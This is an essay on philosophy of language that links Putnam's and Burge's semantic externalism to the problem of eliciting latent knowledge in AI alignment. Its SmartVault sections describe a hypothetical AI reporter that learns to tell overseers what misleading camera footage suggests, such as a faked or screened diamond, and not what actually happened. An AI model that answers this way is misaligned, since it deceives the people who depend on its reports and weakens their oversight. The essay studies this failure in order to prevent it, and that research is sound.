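# The division of linguistic labor: whether experts, ordinary speakers or the questioner decide what a concept covers

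## Why translating a human concept requires choosing whose concept it is

The division of linguistic labor is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thesis that, for words such as "gold," only some members of a community know how to tell what the word covers, and the rest rely on them. The thesis is one answer to the wider question of whose use of a general word determines its extension, the set of things it is true of. When people disagree about that set, either some people's use of the word counts for more than others', or there is no single answer about what belongs in it.

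The same problem arises in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI system may sort the world into categories quite unlike the ones people use. If so, its answer to a question in ordinary words is a kind of translation, which is right or wrong only relative to what those words mean to someone.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and protects it from thieves with a large array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI operates them.

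This AI is built around a predictor, which takes in the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions predicted to produce videos that look good. Some of those actions will be too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might put a fake on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the lens, and the predicted video would still look perfect. Because the tampering determines what the camera shows, the predictor must somehow have represented it to predict the video correctly, so the system contains information that its owner doesn't have.

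Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is on easy scenes, where people can see what happened. But two kinds of reporter would get every easy scene right. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the world into human terms, while the human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the SmartVault report, describes two worlds with identical footage, only one of which contains the diamond. The human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" only in the one with the diamond.

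In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that one family of methods cannot guarantee the direct translator. If developers reward an AI only for its behavior, and their judgment fails somewhere outside the training cases, training may produce the simulator even if all the feedback was correct. But they assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables in a shared language. Without these assumptions, they warn, it may be hard even to define the problem, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model of the world.

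### Ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues call this second difficulty ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI's internal model divides the world into different things and categories than a human's model does. In their example, the human's model has an entry for where the diamond is, with possible values such as "Inside the SmartVault," "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country." The predictor instead has an entry for every position (x, y, z), recording what is there. To translate, the reporter searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the human's options those coordinates belong to, and reports that option.

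Before the search can start, someone has to settle which arrangements of matter count as a diamond and which coordinates count as inside the room. The walls don't settle the second question for every case, such as a stone lodged in the doorway. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to specify the translating functions, or even to say why such functions should exist. They also think that real mismatches will be messier than this one, and that people might not recognize the predictor's categories as abstractions at all.

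It is still unclear how large the mismatch is in practice. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, and they expect superhuman systems to widen the gap. In their clearest example, researchers extracted concepts that were foreign to people from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level, and taught them to four top grandmasters. For language models, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of properties that people and 21 models associate with abstract words. The best model reached a mean correlation of about 0.38 with people, against an estimated ceiling of about 0.97 for people with one another. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models came closer to human ratings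 on most dimensions of meaning, but not on emotion or animacy. Ratings and word associations are indirect evidence, because a model could describe words oddly and still pick out diamonds much as people do.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, read the general record more hopefully. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already shared most of the candidate concepts with adults, and neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret. Wentworth and Lorell then ask when translation is guaranteed. Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ by a hidden variable, and each hidden variable has to account for the whole connection. For Alice's variable Λ, this condition, which they call mediation, is

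P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this exactly when her variable Λ also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either observable alone determines it: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. Two separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and given that temperature, their microscopic states are independent.

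It hardly matters whose version of a concept like temperature an AI translates into, because anyone's version can be computed from anyone else's. Wentworth and Lorell note that a variable of this kind does not always exist. What a diamond is made of is a promising candidate, because any chip of the stone reveals it, but whether the stone is the one its owner bought is a much worse candidate.

### The single human in Christiano's formula

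Before the SmartVault report, Christiano had written down what an idealized version of the human simulator computes:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is a question in natural language.
- ω is the observation someone has received, for instance a video.
- s is a trajectory, a whole course of events in the human's terms, such as which solid objects exist and how they move.
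- O(s) is the observation that trajectory s would produce.
- P is the human's probability distribution over trajectories. It covers both what is likely to be there at the start and how things are likely to move.
- P(s | O(s) = ω) is that distribution after the human has updated on the video, leaving only trajectories that would have produced it.
- Answer is the function that takes a question and a distribution over trajectories and returns an answer. It stands for the meaning of the human's language.

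If the video shows a diamond on a pedestal, nearly all the probability goes to trajectories in which a diamond is there, and a little goes to trajectories in which a thief has put up a screen. Answer then returns "yes."

The intended behavior has one more part:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The primes mark the AI's own model, and c is a map from the AI's trajectories to the human's. Here the AI does the inference. If its model assigns most of the probability to trajectories with a screen in front of the camera, c maps those to human trajectories in which the diamond is gone, and Answer returns "no."

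Both formulas contain one set of human trajectories and one Answer function, so they represent only one human. Christiano and colleagues keep this simplification in the SmartVault report, noting in a footnote that they assume all humans use the same model. Where people understand different things, they would collect labels from many people, have each label the cases they can follow, and treat "the human model" as an informal combination.

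That is a reasonable way to pool knowledge, since someone who knows about cameras and someone who knows about locks have a better P together than either has alone. But it doesn't resolve differences in Answer. Christiano illustrated the map c with an AI that has an unfamiliar taxonomy of plants and must regroup them before it can say how many trees are in a garden. A gardener may count a banana plant as a tree, while a botanist classifies it as a large herb. They can agree on every leaf and stem, and so on the whole trajectory, and still count different numbers of trees. With more than one person, the formula therefore needs an index, with Answer₁ for the gardener and Answer₂ for the botanist. It also needs a separate map c for each of them if they divide up the trajectories differently.

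### The idealized standard

Developers cannot grade a direct translator against what people say after watching the video, because the video may be false. A natural alternative is an idealized judge, an imagined person or group who fully understands what the AI knows and answers in human terms. Christiano and colleagues come close to this by considering only questions that leave no room for doubt once a person knows what is really going on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method, which trains a language model under oversight of varying quality in order to draw on the model's knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator once it is in use.

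Written as a function, the standard is:

Correct(q, w; G) = the answer that members of G would give to question q if they fully understood world w

G is a group of people, possibly a group of one. It is a free parameter because neither the description of the world nor the words of the question alone determine it. Someone has to choose G or show that something about how language works already determines it.

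The members of G may also disagree even when they understand everything, and the function then has no value unless someone adds a rule for combining their answers. Full understanding can also change the judge's concepts along with the judge's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues discuss overseers who think that flu comes from miasma, an invisible something in the air, while their AI has a model of viruses. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party and the overseers ask whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer yes if a virus was responsible, since something real produced the pattern that the overseers use the word for, and no if someone had poisoned the guests. But overseers who had fully absorbed the theory of viruses might well reply that miasma never existed. The answer depends on how much of the old concept the judge keeps while learning the new facts.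 Christiano and colleagues would not count such a case against a training method, because the word was already too unclear.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about words

Full understanding is good at resolving disagreements about facts. In a LessWrong discussion of the *implications of automated ontology identification*, a participant imagines a robotic surgeon that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, and an owner who has never heard of molecular handedness would call the dog healthy. But the dog will starve, because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. The owner and a chemist who calls the dog doomed disagree about a fact, and their disagreement ends when the owner learns the chemistry. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an earlier essay, addresses this sort of difference when it notes that people may vary in how well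 they answer questions. Better-informed judges can resolve such differences.

Two people who both know that a dog has perfect organs and nothing to eat may still disagree about whether it is healthy. They expect exactly the same things to happen but differ over what "healthy" covers, so more information about the dog may never settle their disagreement.

A similar case can arise in the SmartVault. The owner has put a mined diamond on the pedestal. A thief takes it and leaves a laboratory-grown diamond of the same size, cut and clarity. The owner asks, "Is the diamond still there?" Everyone involved knows the full history of both stones, down to the atoms. One person says no, because the original stone is gone. Another says yes, because there is a diamond on the pedestal. A third denies that the new stone is really a diamond. The first two may be answering different questions, one about a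 particular object and the other about a kind of object, while the third disagrees with the second about what counts as that kind of object.

The third view has defenders. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allows sellers to call a stone "laboratory-grown" only if it has essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as a mined diamond, and requires them to make clear that the stone is not mined. Since 1956 the agency had defined a diamond as a natural mineral. In 2018, the trade publication Rapaport reported, it dropped the word "natural" on the grounds that mined stones had been the only kind when it wrote the definition. Martin Rapaport, the chairman of the publication's parent group, objected that the new guidelines had "created confusion and misunderstanding," according to Rapaport's own coverage. The wording is still in dispute. A September 2026 update to National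 Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018) says that CIBJO, the international jewelry confederation, has settled on "synthetic" as the only permitted term for man-made stones of this type. Dealers in mined stones have money at stake, so their objections are weak evidence about what the word means to anyone else, but ignorance of the chemistry does not explain the dispute.

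There are three main candidates for G. The first is scientists who study the kind of thing in question, such as mineralogists for diamonds or physicians for health. The second is ordinary users of the concept, who account for most of the word's use. The third is the questioner, the person or group who asked the question and presumably had some reason for asking it. These groups overlap. For example, a mineralogist who asks a question about diamonds belongs to all three.

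## Putnam's argument and what experts are supposed to fix

The view that scientists should settle what a word covers usually goes back to Putnam. His essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) attacks two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. One is that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. If both were true, two people in exactly the same psychological state would have to use a word for the same things. Putnam argues that they need not, which makes him a semantic externalist, someone who holds that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

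### Elms, pots, rings and water

Putnam's simplest example is that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. All he knew about either was that it is a common deciduous tree. But when he said "elm," he was talking about elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong. His concept of an elm can't explain this, because it was exactly the same as his concept of a beech.

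To rule out some hidden mental difference, Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people speak what sounds like English but with the words "elm" and "beech" swapped. His double there matches him molecule for molecule and thinks in the same words, but when the double says "elm," he means beeches.

Putnam's example of aluminum and molybdenum introduces experts. Suppose only an expert can tell aluminum pots from molybdenum pots. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is the common metal, pots are made of it, and everyone calls it "aluminum." Two cooks, one on each planet, may believe all the same things about their pots, yet their word "aluminum" covers different metals. A metallurgist visiting from Earth could easily discover that the Twin Earth pots are molybdenum.

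Putnam compares the community to a factory. Some people have the job of wearing gold wedding rings, some of selling them, and others of telling whether something is really gold. The wearers care whether their rings are gold or only look like it, but they don't need to be able to test them. Even the sellers don't need this skill if fakes are rare and they can easily consult someone when in doubt. It is enough that some people in the community have methods for recognizing gold.

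In Putnam's most famous example, nobody has such a method. The liquid in the lakes of Twin Earth tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could analyze it, an Earth speaker and his double might have had all the same beliefs about what each called "water." Putnam maintains that the word already covered H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, although it would have taken scientists about fifty years to find this out. He counts on his readers to agree, and experimenters who have since put such cases to ordinary speakers have had mixed results. (People consist largely of water, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out, so the doubles could not really be identical. The elm example avoids this difficulty.)

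Putnam generalizes from the trees and the metals to what he calls the hypothesis of the universality of the division of linguistic labor. The hypothesis is that every linguistic community has some words "whose associated 'criteria' are known only to a subset of the speakers," and that everyone else's use of these words depends on a "structured cooperation" with that subset. He offers this as an empirical claim for sociolinguists to investigate, and he wonders whether some very simple societies might be exceptions. He doesn't apply it to every word, since he thinks "chair" involves no such division and "water" involved none before the rise of chemistry. He compares words like these to a hammer, which one person can use, and words that depend on the division of labor to a steamship, which needs a crew.

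Putnam also argues that, for a word of the steamship kind, the average speaker "does not acquire anything that fixes its extension." Only the state of the whole linguistic community fixes the extension.

### Three claims about experts

It is easy to read more into this than the examples support, because three claims about experts sound much alike:

- Experts can recognize gold. Given a ring, they can tell whether it is gold.
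- Experts know what gold is. They can say what all gold has in common and fool's gold lacks.
- Experts make "gold" mean what it does. What the word covers, even when other people use it, depends on how experts use it.

People can recognize something without knowing much about what it is. A goldsmith who tests rings with acid may know nothing about atoms. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, describes a doctor who reliably diagnoses arthritis from its symptoms but holds many false beliefs about the disease. Neither the skill nor the knowledge gives anyone authority to decide what the word covers. A detective may be the only person who can identify a burglar, but the detective's judgment doesn't make that person a burglar.

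Putnam's examples of trees and metals mostly support the claim about recognition, though people hardly need experts to recognize elms. As Briscoe (2006) recounts in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, Michael Dummett objected that plenty of non-specialists can tell elms from beeches, which look quite different. Dummett thought that someone who can't might readily admit that they don't fully know what "elm" means. But someone can fully understand the word "gold" and still be fooled by a good fake.

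The metallurgists in the aluminum story recognize the metal and know what it is, but the story doesn't show that they determine what the word means. On Twin Earth everybody, including the cooks, calls molybdenum "aluminum," so the difference in extension could come from the cooks' usage as easily as from the metallurgists'. Isolating the experts' authority would require two communities with the same metals, pots and kitchen talk that differed only in what their metallurgists called "aluminum," and Putnam never describes such a pair.

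His water example counts against expert authority as a general account, since in 1750 there were no experts on the composition of water to have any. Putnam himself says that this example doesn't involve the division of linguistic labor, or at least not in the same way, though he mentions that one could extend the division across time, with later chemists doing the work for earlier speakers. What fixes the extension in 1750, on his account, is a set of samples together with the nature of the stuff in them. Someone teaching the word points to a glass and says "this is water." The lesson assumes that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what people nearby have called "water," so it doesn't count if the glass happens to hold gin. After that, the rule is:

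x is water ⇔ x is the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" in the actual world

Establishing that two samples are "the same liquid" may take any amount of scientific work, so a community can have a word with a definite extension long before any member can say exactly what it covers.

The rule also allows a whole community to be wrong. Putnam imagines a piece of metal, X, that a modern laboratory can distinguish from gold but no one in ancient Greece could have. He holds that Archimedes would have called X gold and would have been mistaken. He says we can make that judgment "using the best theory available today." He also argues that Archimedes would have agreed that X wasn't gold if someone had shown him that it behaved unlike his other gold, perhaps by separating into two metals when it melted, and had then explained the difference in structure.

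That second defense uses a judge much like the idealized one in the alignment proposal. Putnam's judge is Archimedes with better information, so the group G contains only the person whose word is being interpreted. Putnam sees that the result depends on how this judge would react. He admits that someone might expect Archimedes to say that X is gold because it has the properties that matter, however it behaves in a furnace. He accepts that we can't be certain about ancient Greek, but he has no serious doubt about modern English.

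Samples and the physical world do not fully determine what a term covers either. Two liquids count as the same if they share their important physical properties, and Putnam says importance is relative to interests. The important properties usually concern what a thing is made of. But "water" may mean chemically pure water in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. An animal from Mars might look just like a tiger but have a silicon chemistry, and whether it is a tiger "depends on the context." Sometimes the samples turn out to have more than one structure. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with quite different compositions. Putnam says that if both H₂O and XYZ had been common on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water.

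The laboratory-grown stone in the SmartVault is a case of this sort. It has the same structure as the mined diamonds that serve as samples, so by Putnam's usual test it is a diamond. Someone who thinks a stone's origin matters can start from the same samples and conclude that it is not a diamond. Putnam's rule does not determine whether structure or origin is the right basis for comparing the stones.

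### Burge's patient

The philosopher Tyler Burge told a version of the story that doesn't involve a hidden structure. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) begins with a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom of it. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

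Burge next imagines that the man's life had gone the same way up to the moment when he first reports his fear. He has the same body, pains, diseases and inner monologue, and he hears and says the same words. The only difference is that "physicians, lexicographers, and informed laymen" also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the man's thigh.

The last stage is Burge's interpretation that, in the second situation, the man doesn't believe he has arthritis in his thigh. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis there, no other word he knows means it either, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. He believes something else, which may well be true. His thoughts differ between the two situations although nothing else about him does, so the difference must come from his social environment.

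Burge's example is better evidence that society influences meaning than anything in Putnam, because the diseases are the same in both situations and only usage varies. It less clearly supports the authority of experts. Gabriel Segal takes the argument to be that expert opinion fixes what the word applies to in each community. But Burge changes the usage of doctors, dictionary writers and informed lay people together, so the example can't show whose usage matters. The doctor has no special standing in the actual situation either, since Burge remarks that any dictionary could have told the patient the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes his conclusion as dependence on the norms of our social environments, which fits his text better than Segal's summary does.

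### Whether speakers have to defer

Many philosophers took Putnam's and Burge's papers to show that people who know little about arthritis can mean the same thing by the word as a rheumatologist because they defer to rheumatologists. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch reject this view and argue that neither Putnam nor Burge held it. They point out that neither philosopher mentions deference in his paper.

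They are right about the wording of Putnam's essay, and Thuns agrees. They also have a plausible reading of his remark that the wearer of a ring can rely on "a special subclass of speakers": if you want to know whether your ring is gold, ask someone who can tell. But that reading doesn't fit Putnam's further claim that the average speaker acquires nothing that fixes the extension of such a word, which is about what the word covers and not just how to find out. Putnam seems to have gone back and forth on whether experts help fix reference. In 1981 he wrote that expert knowledge does not account for what "water" refers to, because the substance itself finishes fixing the reference. In 1997, in a passage that Briscoe quotes, he wrote nearly the opposite, that "the cultural relations of semantic deference between us laypersons and those experts" had everything to do with fixing the reference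 of "gold" in lay speech.

Cappelen and Deutsch's main argument depends on a distinction between two attitudes. In epistemic deference, you believe what the experts tell you about arthritis because they know more about it than you do. In semantic deference, you want your word "arthritis" to refer to whatever the experts use it to refer to. They accept epistemic deference but think it has nothing to do with meaning. Moldovan (2016), in *Deference and Stereotypes*, illustrates the difference with a patient who says "I do not have arthritis" because a physician said so. If the physician is wrong, the patient has said something false, but the sentence's meaning has not changed.

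Cappelen and Deutsch offer several kinds of counterexample to the view that semantic deference is necessary. A man thinks that religious gurus are the real authorities on arthritis and defers to them. A woman regards experts as part of a machinery of repression and refuses on principle to defer to them. Other people have confused ideas about what deferring is. Cappelen and Deutsch say that all of them still mean arthritis by "arthritis." In other cases there are no experts to defer to. Nobody is an expert on tallness, for example, yet people talk about it without trouble. Cappelen once shared a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, the word "quotation" would have kept its meaning.

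The example about confusion is weak because people can do many things, such as balancing on a bicycle, while holding a false theory of how they do them. The tallness example doesn't count against Putnam, who never claimed that every word has experts. The lost flight is a better example. Survivors would still have the word, the books and plenty of quotations, which suggests that a word doesn't need a living expert to keep its extension. Putnam's own water example implies this too.

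The guru's follower and the rebel are the strongest cases, but they count only against a requirement on what speakers must have in their heads. Suppose the gurus teach that arthritis can occur in the thigh, and their follower announces that he has it there. If he means arthritis by the word, as Cappelen and Deutsch insist, then his claim is false, because the word covers only inflammations of the joints, whether or not he accepts this. The example leaves open whether doctors, dictionaries or most speakers have made the word cover what it does, which is the question that matters for choosing a correctness standard, the rule for which answers count as right.

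Cappelen and Deutsch also attack a weaker requirement, due to the philosopher Saul Kripke. On Kripke's account, a name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain, and each new speaker must intend to use it for whatever the previous one used it for. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not meet this requirement. Cappelen and Deutsch reply with Alfred, an anarchist who defers to nobody. His neighbor explains that the noise at night comes from a newborn called Alpha. Alfred has trained himself not to form the intention Kripke requires, but he then complains about "this kid, Alpha," and surely he is talking about the baby. However, Alfred has heard the baby through the wall, so he could be using "Alpha" for the child who keeps him awake, without relying on the chain. A better test would be someone who, like Putnam with elms, had only other people's use of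 the word to rely on and still refused to follow it. It is much less obvious what that person would mean.

They are more convincing when they deny that deference is sufficient. If Bob uses "dog" to mean cats, and Max intends to mean by "dog" whatever Bob means, Max's sentence "I own a dog" doesn't say that he owns a cat. Moldovan reaches a similar conclusion from a case of Burge's, in which a speaker thinks that an "orangutan" is a fruit drink. When she says she drinks orangutans for breakfast, she isn't saying that she drinks apes, even if she sincerely intends to use the word as other English speakers do. Putnam also thought that a speaker must know a little of what her community commonly believes about tigers, even if some of it is wrong, before her word "tiger" counts as the ordinary one.

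Moldovan also describes a failure of deference that bears on the choice of G. A speaker with ties to both Europe and the United States says that she is "a liberal" about same-sex marriage, meaning whatever political experts in "the community" mean by the word. According to Moldovan, American and European experts use it differently, and the speaker doesn't know this. Her deference wrongly assumes a single community with a single use, so it gives her word no definite extension.

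### Who counts as an expert

Even if speakers don't have to defer to experts, experts might still have authority over the word. Cappelen and Deutsch's other objection is more damaging here. Anyone who holds that experts fix the extension of "arthritis" has to say who the experts are, and Cappelen and Deutsch find no good answer.

Knowing the most about the disease, or about the word, does not seem enough to make someone the expert who settles what "arthritis" means. A leading rheumatologist may speak only Mandarin and may never have heard the word, and it is hard to see how her usage could settle what an English word means. A linguist who can trace the word's history and analyze its grammar may be as confused about joints as anyone else.

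That leaves people who know about the disease and also speak English, such as an ordinary doctor. Cappelen and Deutsch object that a world authority whose second language is English might wrongly believe that the English word covers ailments outside the joints. They add that all the leading English-speaking specialists might use a Latin term at work and be careless with "arthritis." If we require the experts to use the English word correctly, there must already be a correct use before they can fix it.

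Philippe De Brabanter and colleagues gave a reasonable answer to the case of the single mistaken specialist. They proposed in 2005, as Thuns reports, that patients defer epistemically to their own doctor but semantically to the medical community. One specialist's mistake then doesn't change what a term covers, because colleagues would correct it. The circle also looks less vicious if the community identifies experts by their role, as in Putnam's factory example. People can find out who assays metal or treats joints without first deciding what "gold" or "arthritis" covers. The Mandarin speaker can contribute too, if English-speaking doctors read her work in translation and revise their categories.

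But this doesn't help when the whole profession is careless. If all rheumatologists spoke loosely and the dictionaries and informed patients did not, an account that gives authority to the role would make everyone else's word follow the loose usage. That may be right for some words and wrong for others, and we can't tell which from the definition of an expert. A developer who sets G to "scientists" has the same problem, and must specify which scientists, which language they are speaking, and whether their working vocabulary or their everyday speech counts.

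Cappelen and Deutsch themselves think people share a meaning because their uses of a word belong to one causal history, and they don't expect anyone to find exact conditions for this. Their view explains how a guru's follower and a doctor can disagree about one disease. It is less helpful when uses within a single history diverge, as the gardener's and the botanist's uses of "tree" do.

### Whether the labor is linguistic

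Briscoe argues that if samples and their structure fix an extension, then experts do not, and the division of labor that Putnam noticed isn't linguistic at all. He thinks Putnam used "fix" in two senses. In the epistemic sense, people fix an extension if they can describe the kind's structure well enough to tell it from its look-alikes, as chemists can for gold and most people can't. In the other sense, whatever fixes an extension determines which things belong to it, whether or not anyone can tell which do.

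An ordinary speaker can fix a word's extension without help. She points to a lump of gold and says that "gold" applies to anything with the same underlying structure, whatever that is. Her rule picks out exactly the same metal as the chemist's symbol Au. When she later takes a ring to an assayer, she learns whether it belongs to the set her word already picked out. So she fixes the word's extension when she acquires it, which Putnam had denied was possible. Briscoe adds, following John McDowell and Philip Pettit, that a natural kind term (a word for a kind found in nature) requires at most that there could be experts, because its samples have a nature that science can discover.

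The argument is convincing for someone who has handled gold and intends the word in this way, though Briscoe makes no claim about what speakers actually intend. The argument works less well for words that people acquire without samples. Putnam didn't know whether anyone could make a pot out of molybdenum, and he may never have knowingly seen any. For such a speaker, Briscoe accepts the philosopher John Searle's suggestion that the speaker's personal concept of an elm might simply be a tree of the species that the experts he relies on call "elm." This is semantic deference, but it comes from the speaker's own intention, and it would work just as well if he relied on people who kept labeled samples and knew nothing else about them.

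Experts also do more than sort things by a structure already fixed by samples. Briscoe cites the philosopher Joseph LaPorte's observation that "topaz" once referred only to a yellow variety of its mineral, while specialists now also apply it to blue, brown and pink varieties. They still keep rubies and sapphires apart, although both are the same compound, Al₂O₃. The chemistry did not require either choice. If experts have any authority over meaning, it probably lies much more in decisions like these, about which similarities count, than in telling whether a particular ring is gold.

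### Whether deference can go on forever

If some speakers borrow a word's meaning from others, it seems that someone must have that meaning without borrowing it. According to the philosopher François Recanati's Groundedness Thesis, borrowing works only if someone at the end of the chain uses the word without deferring. Recanati represents borrowing by an operator, Rₓ(σ), which takes a word σ and a person x and returns a concept with the content that σ has for x. When a casual speaker says "subpoena," x is a lawyer, and the speaker's word means whatever the lawyer's does.

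The thesis explains why some phrases have no content. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield imagines a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened." Each member defers to someone else, and not even the guru understands the phrase. On Recanati's account, the phrase has no content and the members' belief is neither true nor false.

But Woodfield, as Thuns relates, showed that borrowing a word's meaning from particular people gives strange results. A boy named Alf learns the word "synecdoche," a figure of speech, from a teacher who wrongly uses it for a wider class of figures, metonymies. Alf says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A linguist tells him that it isn't, and he accepts the correction. If Alf had borrowed his teacher's meaning, he would have been talking about metonymies, so he and the linguist would never have disagreed. Accepting the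 correction would have changed what he was talking about without changing his mind. If Alf instead defers to the whole community of experts, as De Brabanter and colleagues suggest, he and the linguist do disagree.

Unfortunately, it also removes the person at the end of the chain who uses the word without deferring to anyone. Woodfield describes scientists working together on a disease, each of whom defers to the others on some points, yet the word hardly seems empty. One could say that the group as a whole grounds the word. Thuns objects that on Putnam's account even the group can be wrong, because the nature of the stuff does not depend on what anyone currently believes about it. The thesis would then hold only if speakers deferred to an ideal community of future experts who have finished their inquiries and agree.

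These imagined experts are nearly the same as the idealized judge, with G as the scientists at the end of inquiry. Thuns thinks the idea assumes too much, because nothing guarantees that future speakers will converge on one boundary or that our words already have it. If fishermen centuries ago had also applied "whale" to a huge fish that looked like one, English speakers might have excluded the fish once biologists discovered the difference, or they might have kept the old usage and left biologists to coin a new term. If they had excluded it, they would probably have said that the fish had never been whales, which Thuns calls a retrospective illusion. English speakers did keep the old usage of "reptile," which still leaves out birds, although crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards.

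Thuns therefore gives up the Groundedness Thesis and treats deference mainly as a psychological fact, namely that people speak as if their words had settled boundaries, whether or not they do. If Thuns is right, then for some questions the formula Correct(q, w; G) has no answer that a sufficiently informed judge could discover, and the judge would have to decide.

### Language models as speakers

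Some philosophers have asked whether an AI could depend on human speakers for what its words refer to, as Putnam depended on people who know trees. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer the objection that a system trained only on strings of symbols can't talk about anything outside them. In their example, a logic student named Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a sentence that falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. Although his only real belief about Peano is false, he has said something about Peano, while ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would have said nothing, because Luke has joined a community whose use of the name leads back to the man.

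Like Luke, a language model trained on the same sentence has never met Peano. The strings in its training data are words with a history of use, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may connect them to the world even if the model has no access to it. They think deference to tree experts also helps ordinary speakers refer to beeches, but they base their case for language models on the history of the words. Their argument concerns models that take in only text. The original objection is even weaker for the many current systems that also process images.

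Whether a model belongs to the linguistic community remains uncertain. Mandelkern and Linzen consider that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether models have one. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right that Alfred needs no such intention, this obstacle disappears. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that a model's words can refer even if the model is outside our speech communities.

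If the argument succeeds, the SmartVault reporter's word "diamond" covers diamonds, however oddly the predictor behind it categorizes things. So when the human simulator answers "yes" and a fake is on the pedestal, its answer is a false claim about diamonds, and its developers can't excuse it by saying that the word meant something else.

But a reporter whose words refer may still give false answers. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only about the words a model produces, so their conclusion doesn't establish how the predictor's internal categories map to those words, or which human usage applies. They allow that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training data come from many, and that this could make its reference highly indeterminate. For example, a model trained on gardening forums and botany textbooks has acquired "tree" from both, and that history doesn't determine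 whether its word "tree" covers banana plants.

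## The arguments for deferring to scientists and for deferring to ordinary users

Who settles what a word covers may depend on the word. Hardly anyone would ask a panel of scientists what counts as a game, and hardly anyone would hold a vote on what counts as arthritis. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, distinguish four things that speakers may treat as fixing a word's meaning:

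| What fixes the meaning | Example | Whom the speaker defers to |
|---|---|---|
| A definition adopted by experts | "arthritis" | Experts, as the people entitled to define the word |
| The nature of the thing | "water" | Experts, as the people who know most about the thing |
| The community's usage | "game" | Other speakers in general |
| The speaker's own understanding | "geek" | Nobody |

People also consult dictionaries, parents and teachers. De Brabanter and Leclercq don't count these as further sources, because people trust a dictionary only as far as they expect it to report what experts or other speakers mean.

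### Two ways of deferring to experts

Speakers may defer to experts about both "arthritis" and "water," but for different reasons. If doctors' definition fixes the meaning of "arthritis," and they agree tomorrow to apply the word to a disease of the thigh, then it covers that disease. The doctors can no more be wrong about this than a legislature can be wrong about the speed limit. But if chemists agree that water contains no hydrogen, they are mistaken, and "water" still covers the same liquid.

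Someone who thinks a liquid itself fixes the meaning of its name defers to chemists only because they know the most about the liquid. De Brabanter and Leclercq call this deference provisional. Such a person defers to today's chemists, more to later and better-informed ones, and in the end to "ultimate experts" who have finished investigating and so stand in for the liquid.

For a word that rests on a definition, the idealized judges, G, could be the profession as it is now, with full information about the case at hand. For "water," G would have to be something like the scientists at the end of inquiry whom Thuns discusses.

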